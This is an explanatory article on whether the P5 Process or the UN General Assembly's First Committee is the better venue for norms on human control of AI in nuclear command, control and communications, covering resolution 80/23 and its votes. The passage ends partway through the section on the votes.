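# The P5 Process and the UN First Committee as venues for norms on AI in nuclear command and control

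## Nuclear command and control, and how the two venues work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures that warn a government of attack, inform its leader's decision about nuclear weapons and carry an order to launch or stand down. Armed forces have automated parts of this work since the 1950s. As they add newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI), governments have begun to discuss a norm (a standard of conduct that states expect one another to follow) on what machines may do in NC3. States could set one in either of two diplomatic venues. The P5 Process is a private forum for the five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, or "the P5"). The other venue is the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote.

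### One warning, from sensor to launch

The American system has the fullest public record, so it serves as the example here. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components, which the armed services added piece by piece over decades. Under a requirement known as "always/never", crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. The two halves of this requirement conflict, since a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one.

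Infrared satellites detect the heat of an intercontinental missile's engines within minutes of launch, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom later track the missile as it coasts. By the 1970s, American warning satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to tell a missile's plume from the background, as Hays (2026) recounts in *On the Precipice*. Early-warning systems now rely on rule-based programs, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. These programs apply fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the finding to human operators for validation. They give the same output for the same input, and security planners have historically preferred them because people can follow and check how they reach a result. Machine learning, in which a program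 derives its behaviour from patterns in data, is harder to check. The US Missile Defense Agency has tried AI algorithms for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings.

Officers then have to judge whether the attack is real. The American rule is "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as using two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might trigger an infrared sensor, but it would not produce a matching radar track. AI already helps combine sensor data. At NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack on North America, a tool called Pathfinder fuses data from more than 300 sensors. Mishra and Reiner write that the data previously sat in separate systems and nobody saw all of it together. There are also proposals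 to use AI to distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections. If more and cheaper sensors are added, Hays writes, somebody has to decide how much weight to give their data, because many of the new satellites have not passed the strict nuclear certification that the existing ones have.

If the warning holds up, a series of conference calls begins. Participants assess the data on the first call, confirm the details and present the options in a missile attack conference, and oversee the transmission of any order on the last call. The president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, take part from wherever they are and follow a set script. An intercontinental missile may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and one fired from a submarine only a few. The sequence can also stop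 partway, as it did in 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning and the officers on the first call did not move on to a missile attack conference.

Most of the interest in newer AI concerns this stage. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (TWZ, 2025) reports an example that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave in November 2024. If a president asked how to carry out a course of action, Cotton said, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Hays describes tools closer to a live war game, which would model how an adversary might respond to each American move. He thinks well-designed AI could clear up ambiguous data and so give more people more time to confer, but he also reports the worry that automated aids at this stage could add to the risk of miscalculation.

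The decision belongs to the president alone. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card known as the "biscuit". He can choose a pre-planned strike or one that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis, or he can decline or wait. The United States deliberately does not disclose whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over. American policy does not allow a machine to make this decision. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force told a 2025 symposium that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon.

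If he orders a strike, the command centre in the Pentagon works with Strategic Command to turn the order into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it over several hardened channels at once. Submerged submarines receive it by very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Aircraft can transmit these signals from long trailing antennas. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner for the Air Force's nuclear forces, wants AI to pick the fastest and most secure path for the message, because an operator could not tell which of a hundred routes an enemy had compromised. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software agents that defend military networks against cyberattack on their own. TWZ quotes Ryan Rose, a Space Force colonel on the same panel as Neuman, on using past data to predict when equipment will need maintenance, a more routine proposal that is probably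 easier to accept.

Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two authorised people must act, and neither knows enough to complete the procedure alone. Most American weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authenticated code. Hays sees some use for AI here in verifying messages and spotting anomalies, but he adds that the designers of the locks meant them to slow the process down, which conflicts with software built for speed. Commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

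Other countries run the chain differently, and much less of it is public. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident submarines, telling them what to do if all communications fail. Chinese officials and experts consulted for *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) said that China had no launch-on-warning posture. If that is right, Chinese leaders who received a warning would not have to decide on a response before the missiles landed.

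### Decision support, autonomous launch and the "loop"

Most of the AI in this chain is decision support: software that detects, filters, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. In a fully autonomous launch, a machine would initiate nuclear use with no human decision at that moment. A launch would still be fully autonomous if a leader switched on an automatic system in the morning and it fired in the afternoon without a further human decision. Some software fits neither category. For example, a program that reroutes a message around a jammed link acts without human approval but does not change who decides whether to launch.

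American interest in decision support has grown quickly. Mishra and Reiner point out that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI, whereas Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the same testimony, Strategic Command promised to keep a human "in the loop".

That phrase comes from the debate on conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces it to a Pentagon definition of 2012, under which an operator has to select and authorise specific targets before the weapon engages them. Carried over to NC3, the terms come out as follows:

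- With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person authorises the action.
- With a human on the loop, a system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, a system acts and no person has a part in the action.

Each of these terms describes a single action, not a whole command system. One NC3 network could flag missile launches with no human in the loop, reroute messages with an operator on the loop, and still require the president in the loop for any launch. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless we know which actions it covers. The 2022 US policy covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, which on its face includes the warning stage as well as the crews' execution of the order.

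Ordinary usage is even looser. TWZ wrote that the officers at the 2025 symposium wanted people "in or at least on the loop", but those it quoted directly spoke only of "in". All five nuclear-weapon states have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in some form of words, but as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on how AI may be used in nuclear operations.

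### The NPT and the P5 Process

The five have special status under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties permanently give up nuclear weapons, and Article VI commits every party, the five included, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. China and France acceded only in 1992. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes that the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

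The parties normally meet every five years in a Review Conference, with sessions of a Preparatory Committee in between. The conference tries to adopt a final document by consensus, so a single objection can block it. It adopted one with an action plan in 2010, but failed to reach agreement in 2005, 2015, 2022 and May 2026. In 2026, the president of the conference told delegates that they were unable to agree on the document's substance, L'Orient Today reported in *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*.

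The P5 Process developed alongside this cycle. In February 2008 Des Browne, then the British defence secretary, offered to host a technical conference where the five states' nuclear laboratories would discuss how to verify disarmament. By the time the first conference met in London in September 2009, the agenda had widened and policy officials had largely replaced the scientists. An ambassador from one of the five states told Hoell and Persbo that the focus had since moved from verification to building trust and transparency.

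The five states take turns as chair, or coordinator. The chair organises the main conference and steers the year's work, so the group needs no permanent secretariat, but its pace depends on one government. In 2017 France did not host the conference that the five had announced, and in 2018 Russia, next in the earlier order, did not convene one either, though lower-level meetings continued. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), Russia, China and the United Kingdom have since chaired the group, and France was due to take over in the summer of 2026.

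Below the level of the main conference, senior officials meet on the margins of the Preparatory Committee and the First Committee. Ambassadors meet in Geneva and in Vienna, where they hold monthly dinners that the British ambassador started. Expert groups discuss particular subjects. A typical working-level session took place in Geneva on 23 July 2024, alongside the Preparatory Committee, according to a Russian press release that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints. Nuclear doctrines have been a standing subject, and under China's chair the five agreed that discussing them could help avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

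The P5 Process has no rule book. Officials from the five states told Hoell and Persbo that it was "inherently informal" and warned against trying to define its procedures. The five do not vote, so a joint text appears only if all of them consent. The products so far include joint statements, a glossary of nuclear terms, a five-point workplan for the Review Conference then due in 2020, and briefings for groups of non-nuclear states. None of them creates a legal obligation. The most recent joint statement, from 2022, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

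### The First Committee

The General Assembly opens its session each September and, after the leaders' speeches, divides its agenda among six main committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and usually sits from October into early November. It holds a general debate, then discussions by theme, and then acts on draft resolutions. Outsiders can follow nearly all of it. UN Web TV carries the formal meetings live, and the First Committee is the only main committee entitled to verbatim records, according to the UN's page *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*.

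Any member may put forward a draft, and each has one vote. Under the United Nations' *Rules of procedure*, a majority of the members "present and voting" decides, and an abstention does not count as voting. If 60 states voted for a draft, 50 against and 80 abstained, it would pass with the support of fewer than a third of the UN's members. A draft fails if the vote is tied. The veto that the five hold as permanent members of the Security Council does not apply in the General Assembly.

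A state that dislikes a draft can propose amendments, or ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph so that it can oppose that paragraph while supporting the rest. It can also ask for a recorded vote, which shows how each country voted. Any state except a sponsor of the draft can give an explanation of vote, a formal statement of why it voted as it did. Governments read these statements closely, because a "yes" with a long list of reservations may commit a state to less than the tally suggests.

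The committee adopts drafts as recommendations to the full Assembly, which votes again in plenary some weeks later, usually with slightly different totals. In 2025 a draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East drew 171 votes in favour, 3 against and 3 abstentions in committee, and 173, 3 and 3 in the Assembly, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, went through the same two stages.

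Such resolutions are not legally binding. Reaching Critical Will, in *UN General Assembly First Committee*, argues that they can still be normative because they point to standards of appropriate behaviour and, when adopted by consensus, to subjects ready for negotiation. The Assembly passes 40 to 50 disarmament resolutions every year. Many return annually with little or no change in wording, which lets sponsors build support and opponents restate their objections.

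| | What it can produce | Who can block it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 Process | Joint statements, shared definitions, workplans; no legal force | Any one of the five | The five states themselves |
| First Committee | Draft resolutions, which the General Assembly then votes on; no legal force once adopted | No single state; only a failure to win a majority | All UN members, as a recommendation |

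The other four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, do not belong to the P5 Process. Hoell and Persbo think a conversation that includes them is necessary, since they aim their weapons at one another and at countries inside the NPT. All four are UN members, and their votes in the First Committee count the same as those of the P5. They can also use its procedures, as in 2025, when India, Pakistan and Israel were among the states that asked for votes on a draft about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East.

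## The view that the five nuclear-weapon states should agree on a principle among themselves

The case for leaving the matter to the five begins with their control over their own procedures. A UN vote cannot change the script that American officers follow on a missile warning call, or the letter in a British submarine's safe. Only the governments that own the weapons can do that, and each has some reason to want assurances from the others. Alice Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five worried about an adversary putting advanced AI into its forces first. France, in her reading, worried less about AI as such than about other nuclear states relying on it too heavily.

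The P5 Process also meets in private. A government that wanted to reassure the others would have to tell them something about how its systems work, and it is more likely to do so behind closed doors than in a UN committee that broadcasts its meetings. Because the P5 Process runs on consensus, all five states would have accepted any text it produced, whereas the General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of the states whose weapons it concerns.

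### Proposals for a common text

Thomas Countryman (2025) argues for this most directly in *The Potential of the P5 Process*. A former US assistant secretary of state who now chairs the board of the Arms Control Association, he calls the P5 Process "the handiest tool" the major powers have to begin repairing arms control. AI in nuclear command and control is one of thirteen topics he lists for it. China and the United States had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Countryman wants all five states to adopt the principle, which he words as "humans must be kept in the loop on nuclear-use decisions". He says France and the United Kingdom had already embraced it, which left Russia as the only one of the five that had not.

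He also wants the five to put the principle into practice, though he does not say how. They might do so in part through another item on his list, under which each would review its own procedures for preventing an accidental nuclear war, using a common method, and publish the results.

Saltini had proposed something similar in November 2023, a year before the Chinese-American agreement. Her report came out of a project funded by the US State Department and run by the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders. Experts from all five countries took part. At one workshop they worked through two exercises on how a crisis might escalate if one side believed that its adversary had put AI into its NC3. She recommended that the five jointly promise to keep a human in the loop whenever one of them decides on a launch. She thought they could build this promise on their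 joint statement of January 2022, in which they called reducing strategic risks one of their foremost responsibilities.

She also wants the five states to adopt a moratorium on large language models and similar systems in the riskiest uses within NC3 until engineers can fully interpret them. Her report grades the uses of AI in NC3 by their likely impact. It rates choosing communication paths and monitoring equipment as low, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting courses of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high.

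The two proposals would constrain the five states to very different degrees. A promise to keep a person making the launch decision would require almost no change from a government that already does so. The moratorium could cover the kind of tool General Cotton described, which would give a president options within minutes. It would also have no clear end, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at its output. The United States therefore seems unlikely to sign it.

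Sahil Shah of the Institute for Security and Technology puts more weight on discussion among the five than on an agreed text. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), he asks the five to include technologists in their delegations and suggests a dedicated working group on AI. The five would work towards common minimum standards, including for "meaningful human control over relevant systems". The working group would decide which systems are relevant.

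Some wording for a principle already exists. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over "all actions critical" to a decision on nuclear use, the same broad phrase as in that year's US policy. Countryman's and Saltini's formulas cover only the decision itself. If the five ever drafted a principle, their main choice would probably be between the broad and narrow wording. They could sign a narrow sentence fairly quickly, but a broad one would require some agreement on which actions count as critical, and they would have to discuss how each country's system works to reach it.

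### The glossary and the joint statement of January 2022

The five have produced common texts before, though slowly. At their first conference, in London in September 2009, they considered sharing definitions of nuclear terms. In Paris in 2011 they set up a working group to write a glossary. In Washington in June 2012 they agreed its work plan, with China in the lead, and in Geneva in April 2013 they aimed to submit the result to the 2015 Review Conference. This schedule allowed six years from first discussion to finished glossary, even though most of the five had used the terms for decades and relations among them were much better than they are now. A definition of "human in the loop" would be a natural addition to such a glossary, but there is no reason to expect the five to agree on one faster.

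The same conferences offer some support for the argument from privacy. According to joint statements reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in 2012 the United States briefed the other four states on activities at its Nevada nuclear site and showed them round the centre where it exchanges notifications with other countries under its arms control agreements. The following year the five adopted a standard format for reporting to the other NPT members, which the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* still follows. All four gatherings were main conferences, and none of their joint statements mentions AI.

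After the P5 Process lapsed in 2017 and 2018, delegations met in London in February 2020. France took over as coordinator the next year. The Arms Control Association's *France to Coordinate P5 Process* (2021) reported that, according to a French official, the country hoped for a concrete product on each of the five items in the group's workplan.

The most visible result of the French term was the joint statement on preventing nuclear war. Officials at undersecretary and deputy foreign minister level met in December 2021, and the five governments published the text on 3 January 2022. Its central sentence, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", came from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s. Countryman writes that each of the five insisted on adding language that weakened it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *China, US, UK, France and Russia pledge to avoid nuclear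 war* (2022) quotes the statement's affirmation that nuclear weapons "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", which is close to a defence of having them.

This statement is the nearest precedent for a P5 sentence on AI, which would also be short and require no disclosure. Later events suggest that such a sentence may have limited value. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the statement, and Countryman notes that nuclear threats in that war have raised doubts about the five states' separate promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

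AI entered the public discussion of the P5 Process the day after the statement, when Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told reporters in Beijing that the five should widen their talks beyond nuclear weapons. He named outer space, missile defence and "even AI and other emerging technologies", The Japan Times reported in January 2022. He did not suggest any rule about human control. He also tied AI to missile defence, which would have made the proposal awkward for the United States, since it left the treaty limiting missile interceptors in 2002 and has invested heavily in them since. Nothing public suggests that the other four states took up his proposal.

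### Meetings since the invasion of Ukraine

Senior contacts among the five nearly stopped after February 2022. According to Countryman, officials two bureaucratic levels lower kept meeting over the next three years, but they met less often and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Some participants told him that these talks were often more substantive than the senior ones. The table lists the December 2021 meeting and later meetings about which a government or diplomat has released some detail.

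| Meeting | Chair | Level | Subjects made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | France | Undersecretaries and deputy foreign ministers | Joint statement on preventing nuclear war |
| Riyadh, 29 February 2024 | Russia | Working level | None |
| Geneva, 23 July 2024 | Russia | Working level | None |
| Dubai, 4 December 2024 | China | Experts | Nuclear doctrines |
| Two meetings, the later in December 2025 | United Kingdom | Not published | Doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce it |
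| New York, week of 5 October 2026 | France | Not published | Doctrines and postures, according to diplomats |

AI does not appear in the last column. Someone may still have raised it, and there is no published agenda for the two meetings under Russia's chairmanship. Its absence is harder to explain for the Dubai meeting, because China was in the chair and had agreed with the United States on human control less than three weeks earlier. Countryman had also shared many of his ideas with Chinese officials at the start of their term. Yet the Chinese press release mentions only a candid discussion of doctrines. Sixteen months later, Shah still described the absence of structured P5 talks on how AI affects relations among nuclear-armed states as a growing gap.

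The doctrine talks could have covered AI, since a state's rules for using nuclear weapons include who or what may start a launch. Shah writes for the European Leadership Network that the talks have consisted mostly of formal presentations and have done little to test how one state reads another's posture. He suggests that each government present its own understanding of a rival's doctrine and let the rival correct it. A Chinese official could, for example, explain what he takes the American phrase "human in the loop" to cover, and an American could say where he is wrong. There is no sign that the five have tried anything like this.

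The United Kingdom took the chair in September 2025. Countryman had urged the British government to hold nine or ten meetings a year and to bring undersecretaries back for the last one. It had convened two meetings by the time it submitted its national report to the Review Conference. It also supported a Young Professionals Network, in which younger specialists from the five countries develop ideas outside the official talks. Shah attributes the modest pace partly to British caution about raising the level of the talks or adding to the agenda while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

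The Trump administration also took an interest in the forum, though for other purposes. In February 2026 a senior US official said that taking arms control talks to the P5 was the "next logical, natural step", according to an AFP story on Space War. In April Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that Washington had given Russia, China and the P5 detailed proposals. He mentioned transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but not AI. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

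The Review Conference ended on 22 May without a final document, but France saw some movement among the five. Anne Lazar-Sury, who led the French delegation, said in *Concluding remarks* (2026) that they had committed to start a substantive dialogue on reducing strategic risks and to examine measures that could also help disarmament. She added that France would pursue both as chair of the P5 Process from that summer, but she did not mention AI.

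France then took over. In April its foreign minister had set out an agenda: measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for bombs, the test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. The items quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) do not include AI, although "strategic risks" is broad enough to cover it. The first known meeting under France took place in New York in the week of 5 October, alongside the First Committee. It is known only because several diplomats described it anonymously, and none of the five governments has published an account of the discussion. At a public UN event that same week, Yeaw accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests, in a presentation that several diplomatic observers called "confrontational".

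As of November 2026 there is no public joint text by the five on AI in nuclear command and control.

### The expert meeting of June 2024

Specialists outside government have discussed the subject more openly. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy have run the Normandy P5 Initiative, a dialogue among non-governmental experts from the five countries, since 2021. A session on AI and NC3 in December 2023 went well enough that they devoted the next year's work to the topic. The experts met online on 24 June 2024, a month before the official P5 meeting in Geneva. The conveners published their own summary, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), and said that the participants had not agreed it as a consensus text.

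The experts thought any agreement to limit AI in nuclear systems would be difficult in the political climate of the time. They noted that the five states had not even managed a general declaration that humans would remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. They said states were cautious because governments wanted to protect secrets and keep up with competitors, some people thought the technology too immature to worry about, and some denied any risk.

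Even so, the summary describes such a declaration as one that "ought to be achievable", because the five states had already made similar statements separately or, in the case of the Western three, jointly. Reaching one would take strong direction from their leaders. The P5 Process would be the obvious place for the talks, provided governments sent people who knew the subject. Officials could begin by discussing what each state feared about the others' use of AI and what assurances it could offer, and might end with an understanding not to use the most dangerous systems.

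The experts did not think a human in the loop would be enough. A leader might make the decision personally but rely on a briefing that advisers had compiled with AI. The summary refers to research suggesting that younger staff can be too confident in what AI tells them and lack the skills to challenge it. Many participants thought the main danger was faster decisions, which leave leaders less time to think. Another worry was that a state might be tempted to use its hidden weapons early in a crisis if it believed an adversary's AI could find them all. A declaration about who authorises a launch would not address any of these risks, so the summary also recommends steps that each state could take alone, such as reviewing its safeguards against accidents and practising crisis management.

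According to the summary, many of the experts insisted that AI in NC3 could not be separated from cyber and space threats, which is close to what Fu had said in 2022. Yet the conveners also write that a declaration might be achievable if the five "compartmentalised" the issue. Both could be right, since the five could probably agree on a single sentence about human responsibility without addressing those threats. Talks about which systems are dangerous, however, would soon involve the satellites and networks those systems depend on, and most of the disputes that have kept the official agenda short.

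### Whether the five can still agree

Countryman has become much less hopeful. In March 2026, a year after his proposal, he wrote that the group's recent meetings had "virtually no visible accomplishments" and that neither China nor the United Kingdom had shown enough ambition as chair. He doubted that the five could even repeat their sentence about nuclear war, because each would again want to add explanations that weakened it. His essay appears in *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall’Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), where other contributors are hardly more hopeful. Emmanuelle Maitre, a French analyst, reports that some members of the group have said it cannot adopt any new measures in current circumstances. Nikolai Sokov, who writes on Russia, expected no joint statement at the Review Conference.

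The five might still agree on a sentence about AI. Russia's stated objection, as Sokov describes it, is to transparency, which Moscow says does not always reduce risk and can raise it. That objection would not apply to a bare declaration of human control, which discloses nothing. It would apply to the reviews and working groups that Countryman and Shah want, and the declaration would need those to have any practical effect. In the same collection, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University writes that China intends to be more active on arms control for emerging technologies, including AI. He thinks political statements are the most urgent kind of risk reduction for the five to pursue. Russia and China would therefore have to concede little to join a declaration, but none of the five is known to have proposed a text in the P5 Process.

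Defenders of the forum also have a more modest answer to the charge that it achieves nothing. Countryman wrote in 2025 that the lower-level meetings were the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Maitre counts keeping the group together as a way of building confidence. These are fair reasons to keep meeting, but they do little to suggest that the five will write a norm. A chair whose first concern is to keep all five states attending has good reason to leave divisive subjects off the agenda. Shah also warns against treating the forum as a negotiating body, since its members created it for consultation.

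### The states outside the room

Even a perfect P5 text would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which is a serious gap if the danger lies in any nuclear-armed state automating a launch. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired by one would reach the other in minutes, leaving little time for a human decision and increasing the temptation to let software speed up a response. The four could adopt the same text later, but they might be reluctant to sign up to one written by a group whose membership rests on a treaty that denies them the status of nuclear-weapon states.

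Countryman writes that some non-nuclear NPT members have called the P5 Process a "cartel" that protects the five's monopoly, although most welcomed it at the start. The experts of June 2024 thought that AI in NC3 was primarily a matter for the nuclear-weapon states, but that all countries should take part in discussions about reducing the risk, in small or regional groups if a global forum proved impossible.

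Confidentiality lets officials speak freely, but it also keeps everyone else from knowing what they said. Maitre thinks most of the group's work has to stay confidential, though she would have the five brief other NPT members on their progress. Countryman argued in 2025 that meetings should not aim to produce a communiqué, because drafting one takes time away from understanding the other side. His advice may be good for discussions of doctrine, but other states have to know a norm before they can expect anyone to follow it. If the five had privately assured one another in October 2026 that no machine could launch their weapons, they might all be a little safer, but no other country could hold them to it.

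As a partial solution, Saltini recommends that each of the five states describe how it manages the risks of AI in its national reports to NPT meetings. The five agreed on a common reporting format in 2013, so they could add a heading on AI without creating a new body, and any one of them could start without waiting for the rest. Other states could then ask questions about the written reports, though they would still have to take each government's account of its own systems largely on trust.

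## The view that all UN members should set the norm through the First Committee

If the P5 did agree in private on a principle for AI in nuclear command and control, the other 188 UN members would have no say in it, although a failure could kill their citizens too. Fallout crosses borders, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on other continents. The states that brought the issue to the First Committee reason that every country would suffer from a nuclear war, so every country may ask nuclear-armed states for safeguards against starting one by accident.

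### The sponsors and their argument

Mexico led the effort, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. None of the six has nuclear weapons, and all have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Two have experienced the effects of other countries' nuclear tests. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested bombs at islands that now belong to Kiribati. The catalogue entry for the draft, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists ten additional sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. Nine of the sixteen are in Latin America and the Caribbean, a region that renounced nuclear weapons in a 1967 treaty that Mexico championed.

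The sponsors support their claim with the Final Document of the General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Paragraph 58, which they cite in the preamble to their own text, calls on all states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, so that "the survival of humankind is not endangered". On this reading, the nuclear powers accepted almost fifty years ago that preventing nuclear war concerns all states.

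The sponsors' text asks governments to say publicly what their launch procedures guarantee, but does not try to write those procedures. Being at risk gives a country no power over another's procedures, but asking for a public statement seems reasonable for a country that would have to bear the consequences.

On this view, a resolution can matter even if the states with nuclear weapons vote against it, though the reason is less obvious. The argument is that a resolution sets out specific wording on which each government has to take a public position. If the sponsors bring the text back, a government that opposed it has to defend its vote again, perhaps after an election has changed its leaders. In the meantime, NPT meetings, regional bodies and national parliaments can quote the text. Over the years, a nuclear-armed state that refused to describe its safeguards would start to look unusual,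 and one that considered automating a launch would know how most of the world would judge it.

Supporters also see a role for countries without nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, published while the committee was still debating the draft, urged all states to vote for it and then help develop the common understandings it calls for. The disarmament group was worried partly about technology companies, which it said were already pushing their way into nuclear systems. Many of those companies sell to governments without nuclear weapons, which might at least ask what else the products are used for.

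The First Committee also reaches India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, each of which had to decide how to vote on the Mexican draft.

### What the Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23

The General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is two pages long and mostly preamble. The Assembly first reaffirms that only the elimination of nuclear weapons would be an absolute guarantee against their use, and that risk-reduction measures are no substitute for disarmament. That opening matters to the sponsors, who would not want a rule about AI to make nuclear weapons look more acceptable. It probably makes the text less attractive to governments that rely on the weapons.

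In the preamble, the Assembly warns that if AI drives decisions in NC3, people may lose control over those decisions, receive distorted information and have less time to act, above all at the point of launch. It also warns that AI systems can malfunction, be hacked by an enemy, pick up biases from their training data or design, and "hallucinate", or produce false output that looks plausible. Hallucination is mainly a problem of newer generative models. The rule-based programs that run early warning today can make errors, but not of this kind. The Assembly also sees a possible benefit, since AI might help inspectors verify that states have disarmed.

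The preamble mentions four of the five nuclear-weapon states, all but Russia, because of pledges they had already made. The Assembly takes note of the Chinese-American affirmation of 16 November 2024 on the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it urges other states to make similar declarations. It also notes the long-standing French and British policy on "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States made the same broad commitment with France and Britain in 2022, but the preamble mentions only its narrower affirmation with China.

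In the first of four numbered paragraphs, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The demand has no legal force, though the verb is about as strong as any the Assembly uses. It covers much more than the launch decision, because NC3 also includes sensors, message routing and the software that prepares options. Because of the word "including", the demand also applies to systems without AI, such as an old mechanical trigger.

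The Assembly does not define "control" or "oversight". A person in the loop clearly has control, while a person on the loop has oversight and perhaps control as well. DARPA, for example, is developing software agents to defend military networks on their own. If the United States used them in NC3, a strict reader might say it had breached paragraph 1, because nobody approves each move. A more relaxed reader would accept them if an officer supervised the agents and could switch them off. The resolution gives no way to choose between these readings, so every government can apply the one that suits it.

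In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges any nuclear-weapon state without a published policy on the subject to issue one. The state would commit to keeping NC3 systems that use AI under human control and oversight, and to ensuring that they do not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should put these commitments into operation as well as affirm them, so a single sentence in a speech would fall short. A government would have to explain something about how it meets them, for example which orders need a human signature or how it tests software before connecting it to a warning system.

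The words "initiate decisions" plainly rule out a machine that launches a weapon by itself. They might also cover software that detects an attack and automatically summons the president to a conference call, since such a program starts the process of deciding. The sponsors presumably did not mean to forbid that, and a future draft could avoid the problem by referring to the use of weapons instead.

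The Assembly also urges these states to inform "relevant forums", voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", about their policies and how they carry them out. A government could comply while keeping every technical detail secret. Paragraph 2 also applies only to "nuclear-weapon States", the NPT's term for the five, although paragraph 1 has no such limit. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could reasonably claim that paragraph 2 does not address them, which weakens one of the main arguments for using the First Committee.

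In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" for the UN's disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control, each within its own mandate. For instance, NPT parties could discuss a format for reporting on AI, or members of a regional forum could compare definitions. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not assign the work to a specific body.

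In paragraph 4, the Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026, and this is the only follow-up the resolution guarantees. The First Committee can do more. In 2025 it voted by 167 to 2, with 2 abstentions, for a draft setting up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The sponsors of the AI text did not ask for an expert group or even a report from the Secretary-General, perhaps because they judged that a modest first text would win more votes.

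### The two votes

The First Committee adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that China abstained and that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi, Israel and North Korea.

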